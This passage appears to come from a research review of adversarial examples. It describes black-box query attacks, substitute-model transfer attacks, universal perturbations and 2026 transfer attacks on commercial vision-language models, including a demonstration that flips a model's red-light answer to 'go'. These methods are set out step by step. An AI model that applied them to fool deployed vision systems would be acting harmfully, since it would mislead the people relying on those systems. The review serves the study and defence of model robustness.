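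If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient. The obvious way is to raise and lower one colour value at a time and note how the probability changes, but for Inception v3 that takes over half a million queries per gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead change all values at once in random directions u₁ to uₙ:

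g = (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

P is the probability of the target class, and σ is a small step. The sum weights each direction positively if it raises P and negatively if it lowers P. The estimate is rough, but PGD uses only its signs and recomputes it at every step.

They attacked Inception v3 with ε = 0.05 and a random target label for each image:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
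|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the second case, the attacker cannot start from the original photograph, because the target class is not its top label and the target's probability is therefore hidden. The attacker instead starts with a picture of the target class and gradually blends in the original, taking gradient steps that keep the target on top. With labels alone, the attacker estimates a score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the classifier still returns the target label. This repetition accounts for most of the rise in queries. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500 for one commercial image classifier. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 with all probabilities and about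 $6,500 with labels only. They also used the second method to make Google's image-recognition service return labels they had chosen.

The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*) uses only the classifier's label and estimates no gradient. It starts from an image that already gets a label that would be wrong for the original, such as random noise or a photograph of the target class. At each iteration, the program takes a short random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, then a small step towards the original. It keeps the new image if the label is still wrong and otherwise returns to the previous one. The image therefore moves along the decision boundary and gets closer to the original. Where the boundary is locally flat, about half of the random steps should keep the wrong label, so the program shortens those steps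 if far fewer do.

With enough queries, the walk finds changes about as small as those found by the gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, its median squared change per value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini and Wagner attack at its default settings and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool. On MNIST, the Carlini and Wagner attack found smaller changes than the walk. *ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of queries by comparing two directions at a single distance, chosen so that one direction changes the label and the other does not, instead of locating the boundary along each.

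### Testing the linear explanation

The success of FGSM and the nearly straight logits that Carlini and Wagner measured both support the linear explanation. The explanation also predicts that a model that behaves almost linearly should be confident about images unlike anything in its training data, because a linear score keeps growing with distance from the decision boundary. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to their MNIST models, the maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the noise images, and softmax regression did so for 59.8%. An RBF network, whose confidence falls with distance from a stored typical example, did so for none of them.

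The RBF network also behaved differently under FGSM at ε = 0.25. It mislabelled 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single linear step is a poor attack on a strongly nonlinear model. RBF networks also generalise badly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried had high training error whenever they were nonlinear enough to resist the attack.

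*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of local linearity by computing where a network switches from one linear piece to another along a line from an image. The path to an FGSM example crossed many pieces, and FGSM directions tended to cross them more densely than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but the result rules out only the strict version, in which a single linear function describes the whole neighbourhood. A curve made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight, and FGSM works as long as most of the gradient's signs stay useful. Mądry and colleagues found that for small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to come close to PGD, while for larger perturbations the match with the original gradient gets worse.

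Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument about dimension. The perturbation's effect grows with n, but so does the score of the image itself, so their ratio need not change. They trained one linear classifier on 3s and 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had a test error of 2.7%, and both needed a change of about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square) before 99% of digits were misclassified, although the second had over 50 times as many inputs. Enlarging a digit adds hardly any new information, so the test is weak evidence about richer photographs. But it does show that the number of inputs alone does not make a classifier fragile, though that number does explain why a chosen perturbation is so much more effective than random noise.

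Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Their images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and give each of the 5,000 pixels on the right the same weight, m. The two classes' scores therefore differ by 5,000m, and the boundary lies 2,500m from each. A perturbation of size ε shifts the score by 5,000mε, so the attacker needs ε = 0.5, however many pixels there are. A perturbation that large turns the right half grey, and a person couldn't name the class either. Linear behaviour in many dimensions is therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues claimed. The classifier must also give weight to inputs on which the classes barely differ.

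Tanay and Griffin explain how a classifier's boundary might come to lie close to the data. Suppose x₁ is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and x₂ is always 0. The rule "dog if x₁ > 0" puts every image at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The rule "dog if x₁ + 10x₂ > 0" gives the same answers on all the data, but its boundary is tilted, and an attacker who also changes x₂ can cross it by moving an image only 1/√101 ≈ 0.1. Real images vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting the boundary can change some answers, but the fraction can be tiny. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, where the variance is a million times smaller in the tilting direction, turning the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the answer for only 0.2% of the data.

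Overfitting can produce such tilts. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise, which no rule can classify reliably. With regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights, the classifier's weights pointed within 3° of the difference between the two class averages. Without the penalty, the weights turned 87° away from that difference, which let the classifier fit the noise images perfectly. A barely visible, noise-like perturbation, similar to those that fool deep networks, then fooled it. On 3s and 7s, test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularization, and the overfitted classifiers were less accurate and easier to fool.

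Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks fail for a similar reason, but they did not test this and said they didn't know whether regularization could fix it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt. Ordinary regularization failed in one of Tanay and Griffin's linear cases. They rescaled the digits so that every direction had the same variance, a common preprocessing step, and then trained a regularized classifier. Its test error was only 1.5%, yet changes on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool it. Rounding errors in the rescaling caused part of this fragility, and random noise could fool the classifier too.

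## Why a perturbation made for one model fools another

Each of the attacks described so far computes a perturbation for one particular network, but that perturbation can also fool separately trained networks with different weights. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for one network on several others and found that many caused errors. Researchers call this transfer, and it can let an attacker fool a model without seeing its weights.

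### The transfer tables of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues used the same six MNIST classifiers for which they had measured the distance to the nearest error. For each classifier, they altered the training images until it got all of them wrong, then gave those images to the other five. The table shows some of the resulting error rates, with a row for each set of images and a column for each classifier tested on them.

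| Images altered to fool | Sigmoid network, 100 + 100 | Sigmoid network, 200 + 200 | Linear, weight decay 1 | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 2% | 3.9% | 22.7% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 48.1% | 47% | 100% | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid network, 100 + 100 | 100% | 6.6% | 21.1% | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid network, 200 + 200 | 20.3% | 100% | 23.8% | 0.065 |
| None (Gaussian noise) | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 0.1 |
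| None (unaltered images) | 0% | 0% | 21.2% | 0 |

The images made for the 200 + 200 network caused a 20.3% error rate in the 100 + 100 network, whereas Gaussian noise caused no errors in that network, even with a larger distortion.

The rows are hard to compare because the amount of distortion differs between them. The images made for the heavily penalised linear classifier fooled the sigmoid networks almost half the time, but their distortion was more than twice that of the images made for the 200 + 200 network. This linear classifier also gets 21.2% of unaltered images wrong, so the error rates of 21% to 24% in its column are hardly evidence of transfer.

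All six classifiers had learned from the same images, which might explain why they shared errors. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, then perturbed the test images to fool each network. The perturbations made for one of the first two networks caused the other to misclassify 26.2% of the images, but the third network misclassified only 5.9%. Each network misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images.

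These perturbations were as small as the attack could make them, so they barely crossed the decision boundary of the network they were made for. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged them from a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Across all pairs of networks trained on different halves of the data, the enlarged perturbations caused error rates of 22% to 50%, compared with less than 3% for noise of the same size.

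Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested transfer between different kinds of model. Adversarial examples made for logistic regression fooled a decision tree 87.42% of the time, although a decision tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests and has no gradient for an attack to use. A neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made for. The examples made for logistic regression also fooled a majority vote of five different models 44.14% of the time.

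### Attacking through a substitute

A black-box attacker can exploit transfer by training a substitute model and crafting adversarial examples against it, which may also fool the target. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, notes that this takes some luck if the attacker trains the substitute on unrelated data. The attack is more likely to work if the attacker trains the substitute to copy the target's outputs.

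Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, worked out how to do this with few queries:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels it returns.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. For each image, compute the gradient of the substitute's score for the recorded label. Add a new image to the set by moving every pixel a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
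5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, sending only the new images to the target.
6. Attack the substitute with FGSM and submit the results to the target.

Step 4 doubles the set in each round, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds. It places the new images where the substitute's output changes quickly, and the target's labels for them help the attacker locate the target's decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing queries with random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from them.

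They tested the attack on three commercial services that trained classifiers for customers. The network trained by MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits. When the researchers instead started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute labelled only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but MetaMind's network still mislabelled 78.72% of the altered ones, so the attack can work even when the substitute is a poor classifier. With a logistic regression substitute and 800 queries, Amazon's model mislabelled 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's mislabelled 88.94%.

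These results are less alarming than they sound. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST to the services and attacked the resulting models, not the companies' own products. The models were also weak for MNIST, with clean accuracies of 92% to 95%, and the error rates include mistakes they would have made on unaltered digits. The perturbations were large too, at ε = 0.3. On a target that the researchers trained, the share of altered digits that fooled it rose from 22.35% at ε = 0.25 to 85.22% at ε = 0.5.

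Once the substitute is ready, the attacker can use it to make adversarial examples from any number of images without further queries. The query attacks of Ilyas and colleagues need new queries for each image.

### Transferring a chosen label

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied transfer between five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Untargeted adversarial examples made for one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples, which are meant to produce a specific wrong label, always succeeded on the network they were made for but produced that label on another network at most 4% of the time.

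The perturbations had a root mean square size of about 23 colour steps out of 255, more than ten times the 1.7 steps in the 2013 ostrich pictures. Liu and colleagues could fool each network with changes of less than 2 steps, but those changes transferred poorly.

An image altered to make one network give a chosen wrong label rarely gets that label from another network. To see why, researchers altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it, and plotted the label that each of five networks gave at every point of this plane. Each network gave the correct label only in a central region, and the borders of these regions nearly coincided. Farther out, the networks gave different wrong labels. An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the shared central region, whereas a targeted attack has to reach a point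 where both networks give the chosen label. Each network gave only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels anywhere on the plane, so most possible target labels did not appear there.

Unlike the other networks, VGG-16 also had a small area inside its central region where it misclassified images. An adversarial example in that area would fool VGG-16 alone, which may be why small perturbations transfer so poorly. The area looks like one of the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had imagined, though it appears in a flat slice around a single photograph.

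Liu and colleagues guessed that an image which fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They attacked four networks at once by minimizing

−log( ¼ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) )

where each p is the probability that one of the four gives to the target label. They then tested the image on the fifth network.

| Network left out | Chosen label, best single source | Chosen label, four sources | Any wrong label, four sources |
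|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% |

The targeted attacks built from four networks used somewhat larger changes, about 30 colour steps, but larger changes did not help when the attack used a single source network. The untargeted attacks built from four networks needed only about 17 steps. The chosen label transferred best to the ResNets, probably because two close relatives were always among the four source networks.

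Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its training data or model. Of the targeted examples made with four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% received labels close to the chosen target. For examples made with VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai used different labels from ImageNet, so the researchers judged by eye whether a label was close.

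### One perturbation for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found perturbations that transfer between images as well as between networks. They started with a perturbation v equal to zero and went through a set of images one at a time. Whenever adding v to an image left the network's label unchanged, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would flip the label, and added that change to v. If v had grown beyond the permitted size, they projected it back to within that size. They repeated the pass until v changed the labels of enough images.

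They made each perturbation from 10,000 training images with an L-infinity limit of 10 colour steps, then added it to 50,000 ImageNet photographs that had not been used to make it.

| Perturbation made for | Labels changed in that network | Labels changed in five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
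| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

These rates count every changed label, including labels that were already wrong, so they don't equal the drop in accuracy. Even so, an attacker could compute one pattern in advance and add it to any photograph. For GoogLeNet, a pattern built from just 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of the labels.

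The perturbations tended to push images towards a few dominant labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large regions of the image space. A network has many such perturbations, and processing the same images in a different order produces a different one. After the researchers trained VGG-F further on images altered using a set of ten perturbations, a newly computed one still changed the network's label for 76.2% of images.

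### Why different models make the same errors

One explanation is that separately trained models have similar gradients. Suppose that both models' losses are nearly linear close to an image. Let gₛ be the gradient of the substitute's loss and gₜ the gradient of the target's loss. If the attacker moves the image a distance ε along gₛ, the target's loss rises by about

ε · ‖gₜ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With the target's own gradient, the attacker would achieve ε · ‖gₜ‖, so a transfer attack keeps a share cos θ of the full effect. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, accordingly trace transfer to the size of the target's gradient, which measures how fragile the target is, and to how well the two gradients align.

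Two logistic regression models trained on different sets of 3s and 7s learn similar weights. The gradient of a linear model points along its weights, so the two models' gradients are similar too. Goodfellow and colleagues had used this alignment to explain transfer. But Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were nearly at right angles to one another. A single step along one network's gradient still fooled the others 75% to 93% of the time at the large distortion they used.

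A calculation by Tramèr and colleagues helps to reconcile these findings. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance h from the image. A perturbation of length ε crosses it if the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the shortest path to the boundary is greater than h/ε. If ε is ten times h, a cosine just above 0.1 is enough, so even a perturbation nearly parallel to the boundary can cross it. Up to about (ε/h)² mutually perpendicular directions can reach the boundary, which is about a hundred in this example. Two models can therefore have very different gradients and still share many directions that lead to errors.

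Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions in which perturbing an image fooled their fully connected MNIST network. About 25 of these directions also fooled a deeper fully connected network, and random mixtures of the 44 fooled it 89% of the time. For their convolutional network, only about 2 of 15 directions also fooled a second convolutional network, though mixtures of the 15 fooled it 63% of the time.

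They also measured the distance between the models' boundaries. Along the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image and 0.32 from the second network's boundary. A perturbation about a fifth longer than the minimum needed to fool the first network should therefore often fool both. This fits the 2013 results, in which stretching the perturbations made them transfer much better. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together along random directions and towards a real image of another class.

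Models may have similar decision boundaries because they learn from similar data. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the images of 3s and the images of 7s, then shifted each digit towards the other class's average by an L2 distance of 4, without using any model. The digits stayed readable, though some images showed a faint trace of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The same perturbation fooled all three because each relied partly on the difference between the averages. This fits a later theory that models learn the same fragile patterns from the data.

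If shared patterns cause transfer, adversarial examples should not transfer between models that rely on different patterns. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by altering two central pixels in their images of 3s and 7s, so that the two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can use this clue because it multiplies pixels together, but a linear model can't, because neither pixel predicts the digit on its own. Both models remained easy to fool, but an attack based on the linear model's weights did not fool the quadratic model, and tampering with the two pixels did not fool the linear model. On the original digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between them. Two accurate models can therefore both be easy to fool without sharing adversarial examples, although real photographs are unlikely to contain such a simple clue.

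Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models usually make better substitutes. A complex model's loss can have many small peaks that depend on the particular images it was trained on. An attack may stop at one of these peaks and produce a perturbation that fails even against the same kind of model trained on other data. A simpler model's loss has fewer such peaks, so the attack is more likely to find a direction that other models share. Their experiments with handwritten digits, faces and Android malware confirmed this.

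The 2013 tables only partly support this. The heavily penalised linear classifier was the best source, but its perturbations were also the largest. The lightly penalised one was also linear, yet images made to fool it fooled the sigmoid networks less than 4% of the time. A linear model with little penalty on its weights can still overfit, so a substitute shouldn't be chosen by its number of layers alone.

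### What a failed transfer attack shows

Transfer rates vary too much with the size of the perturbation for a single figure to describe them. In the full 2013 table, which used the smallest perturbations the attack could find, 27 of the 30 pairs of different classifiers had error rates below 50%. The universal perturbations changed less than half of the labels in 17 of 30 pairs. Liu and colleagues' untargeted attacks succeeded more than half the time for every pair, but with much larger changes. Transfer attacks with a small ε often fail against undefended networks too, so such a failure doesn't by itself show that a defense works.

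Transfer also depends on how similar the two models are, and their architecture names are only a rough guide to that similarity. Universal perturbations transferred unusually well between VGG-16 and VGG-19. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, examples made for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as examples made for the other two ResNets did.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples recomputed against it during training, can reduce transfer sharply. Papernot and colleagues trained one MNIST network on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15 and another at ε = 0.3. They then attacked each network both directly with FGSM and through a substitute:

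| ε in training | ε in attack | Success of direct attack | Success through substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the last row, the attack through the substitute missed about two thirds of the errors that the direct attack found. In the first row, the direct attack missed most of the errors found through the substitute, a sign that the network's own gradients were a poor guide for the direct attack. An evaluator should therefore count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks.

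Companies that deploy a classifier may still want to know how vulnerable it is to attackers who have only substitute models. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test every possible substitute and propose choosing a few by their similarity to the target. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when pairs of inputs that produce similar internal activations in one network also do so in the other. Convolutional networks mostly score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another. Cox and Bunzel suggest testing with at least one substitute that scores above roughly 0.55 and one below roughly 0.35, preferably with five or more substitutes in total, then using regression to estimate the risk from the results.

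Including dissimilar substitutes is sensible because they may reveal errors that models similar to the target do not share. But Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, so they have not shown that their estimate predicts how often real transfer attacks succeed. Similar activations also do not guarantee similar decision boundaries, and five substitutes would be a small sample of models for fitting a regression.

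## Whether more accurate image models are more robust

The definitions don't determine whether more accurate networks also tend to be harder to fool in practice. The six MNIST classifiers from 2013 were too few and too simple to establish whether this is true.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 standard ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017, all built for accuracy and drawn from seven architecture families. Their accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 41.5% for a tiny MobileNet, built for phones, to 82.7% for NASNet, which a search program designed.

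The researchers drew 1,000 images at random, left out those that a network already got wrong, and ran white-box attacks on the rest. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. For L-infinity they repeated the gradient sign step, much as PGD does, and for L2 they used the Carlini and Wagner attack. Both succeeded on nearly every image for every network, so success rates could not separate the networks. Su and colleagues instead searched for the smallest perturbation that worked and compared its average size. For L-infinity they report

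distance = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

which gives about 0.038 for AlexNet, with 56.9% accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet. On the 0–255 scale, that is roughly ten steps against three. Each halving of the error rate shortens the distance by 0.02. Su and colleagues concluded that designers had sacrificed robustness for accuracy.

The formula is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Su and colleagues fitted it to only six of the 18 networks, those on the Pareto frontier, where no other network beat them on both accuracy and robustness. Choosing networks this way guarantees a downward slope, because if one of the six had been both more accurate and more robust than another, the other would have been excluded. The measurements do show that none of the 18 networks was both the most accurate and the most robust.

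The other twelve networks don't fit the line. One MobileNet was among the easiest to fool even though its accuracy was low, at 59.1%, close to AlexNet's. Going from 50 to 152 layers raised the accuracy of ResNets from 75.6% to 77.8% and made them slightly harder to fool, as measured by L-infinity distance. Networks of the same family mostly had similar robustness whatever their size, and Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size.

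The trend was the same on 327 images that all 18 networks labelled correctly. This rules out the possibility that the trend arose only because more accurate networks were tested on more of the difficult images, which may lie closer to a decision boundary.

The line also can't hold at much higher accuracies, because the L2 version reaches a distance of zero at about 85%. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used two networks with accuracies of 86.3% and 86.6%, for which the line predicts a negative distance. The line describes a small set of networks up to 2017 and is of little use for later ones. Even AlexNet, the hardest of the 18 to fool, gave an arbitrary wrong label after a change of about ten steps.

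### Natural changes and chosen perturbations

"Robust" can also mean that a network copes with natural changes such as a new camera, fog or a noisy sensor, and progress on this has been much clearer. *ImageNet-C*, a test set from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019), applies 75 common corruptions to ImageNet photographs, and the networks of the time did poorly on it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested a milder change by collecting new test images, following the original procedures for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet images and by 3% to 15% on the CIFAR-10 ones. But the networks that were more accurate on the old images were also more accurate on the new ones, and by a wider margin.

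Larger networks and larger training sets have helped too. Veerabadran and colleagues note that the gap between people and machines on corrupted images is narrowing with scale, and that machines already beat people on some kinds of noise.

None of this has to carry over to adversarial examples. A test with fog or new photographs uses images that nobody chose with the network's weaknesses in mind, so a network can make half as many mistakes in fog while its nearest adversarial examples remain just as close. For example, the undefended network on the RobustBench leaderboard copes with most corruptions but fails under every attack.

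The evidence on whether scale also helps against attacks is mixed. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that more training compute, without adversarial training, has brought little or no improvement. Veerabadran and colleagues cite two studies in which networks resisted attacks better after training on more images. Both can be true if more data moves the nearest misclassified images slightly further from the original image, but still within the range of perturbations an attacker may use.

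### Attacks through the image encoder

The networks that Su and colleagues tested were convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use self-attention to combine information from all of them at every layer. Vision-language models such as GPT-5 can answer questions about a picture. In a typical design, an encoder turns the picture into vectors, which a language model processes together with the user's question. CLIP, a widely used image encoder, was trained on pictures and captions to give matching pairs similar vectors. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, point out that many vision-language models use pre-trained encoders such as CLIP and may inherit their weaknesses.

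NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates a white-box attack on PaliGemma 2, a small open model with a CLIP-type encoder. The model is given an image of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" The attack uses PGD to raise the logit of "go" and lower that of "stop". After four steps "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8, but after eight "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty by 13.7 to 5.6. The same method made the model answer "eject", since a vision-language model can output any word in its vocabulary. The demonstration uses only one image, so it gives no success rate, but PGD needed hardly any adapting to work on this model.

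Attack success rates vary widely among other small open models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks at the larger limits succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B but about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision may have a more robust architecture, or the attack may be poorly suited to it.

### Commercial models in 2026

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, so researchers attack these models by transfer. They pick a target picture x_t and change the original x until several open encoders f₁ to f_k give the two pictures similar vectors:

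maximize Σᵢ cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x_t)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

They then ask the commercial model to describe the altered picture. Using several encoders makes sense because Su and colleagues found that most adversarial examples transferred only within one architecture family, except those made for VGG networks.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used eight encoders. They also covered parts of the picture, asked an open vision-language model what it showed, and concentrated the perturbation on the regions that most affected the answers. They limited the perturbation to ε = 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet. For each of 100 pairs of pictures, the commercial model described both the altered picture and the target. An automatic grader rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with 0.3 as the threshold for success. GPT-4o also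 checked how many of three keywords for the target appeared in the description of the altered picture.

| Model | Similarity of at least 0.3 | At least one keyword | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 88% | 35% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81% | 81% | 26% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 73% | 24% | 10% |

People who checked 300 results agreed with the grader 93.7% of the time. Still, 0.3 is a lenient threshold. GPT-5's description usually had something in common with the target, but it contained all three keywords less than a fifth of the time.

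A stricter threshold gives far lower success rates. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) sets the threshold at a similarity of 0.9. At that threshold, its own attack succeeded on 3.3% of pictures for GPT-5.4, 4.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, all with reasoning modes on.

These papers differ in more than their thresholds. Both tested an older method, FOA-Attack, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that 20% of descriptions scored at least 0.3. Even if all of those had scored a perfect 1 and the rest just under 0.3, the average would have been below 0.44, but the other paper reports an average of 0.444. The pictures or settings must also have differed, so rates from different papers can't be directly compared model by model.

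It is safer to compare models within one paper. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) gives success rates at a threshold of 0.8 for an older attack and for its own:

| Model | M-Attack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
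| Claude 4.6 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2% | 30.7% |

GPT-5.4 was much harder to fool than GPT-4o, Gemini barely changed, and the newer Claude was somewhat easier to fool than the older one. So newer models are not reliably more robust. Even GPT-5.4's large improvement might only mean that its encoder resembles open encoders less than GPT-4o's did.

A weak transfer attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. In tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, M-Attack succeeded on 96% of pictures for GPT-5 but only 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their own attack succeeded on 64% for Claude without querying it while making the perturbation, and on 70% when they used 121 queries per picture to find the regions that mattered for Claude's output.

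Larger models weren't consistently harder to fool either. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack succeeded on 53% of pictures for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, and on 72% for the 7-billion version. One possible reason is that a targeted attack works only if the model recognises what the attacker has planted, and the larger version may be better at recognising it. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used a different task, judging whether a caption matches a picture. Its attack, which altered both the picture and the caption, succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini, 50% on GPT-5 mini and 35% on the smaller GPT-5 nano.

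The universal perturbations of 2016 changed labels but weren't designed to produce a chosen one. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) used a single perturbation for each target. On new pictures, it steered GPT-4o's descriptions towards the target 61.7% of the time and Gemini 2.0's 56.7% of the time.

None of these results cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. They also all come from transfer attacks, so a white-box attacker would probably succeed more often.

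### More computation per answer

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model resists attacks better if it spends more computation on reasoning before it answers. Most of their experiments used text, but one used a version of o1 that accepts images. They gave it photographs altered within ε = 16/255 to fool Bard, an earlier Google model, and listed the possible labels in the prompt. Its accuracy on the altered photographs rose consistently with more computation. Its accuracy on the unaltered versions also rose, so part of the gain may be better classification in general.

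The attack in this experiment was weak. Nobody had adapted the images to o1, and they had fooled GPT-4V, another OpenAI model, only 45% of the time. Zaremba and colleagues leave stronger image attacks to future research.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tried stronger, white-box attacks on open models. Extra computation did little for a model whose encoder had received only light adversarial training. The paper concludes that light training can be enough for extra computation to help, but only if the attacked images stay close to the model's training data. Results on commercial models don't suggest a large effect either. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack succeeded on 64% of pictures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning and 60% with it, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 pairs.

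### Whether the same perturbations affect people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial examples made for neural networks also fool people. They computed perturbations against ten ImageNet networks, some of which first blurred the image roughly as the eye does, and showed the altered photographs to 38 people for about 70 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns. Viewers had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were limited to ε = 32/255, which is large enough to see but too small to make someone with time to look mistake a cat for a dog.

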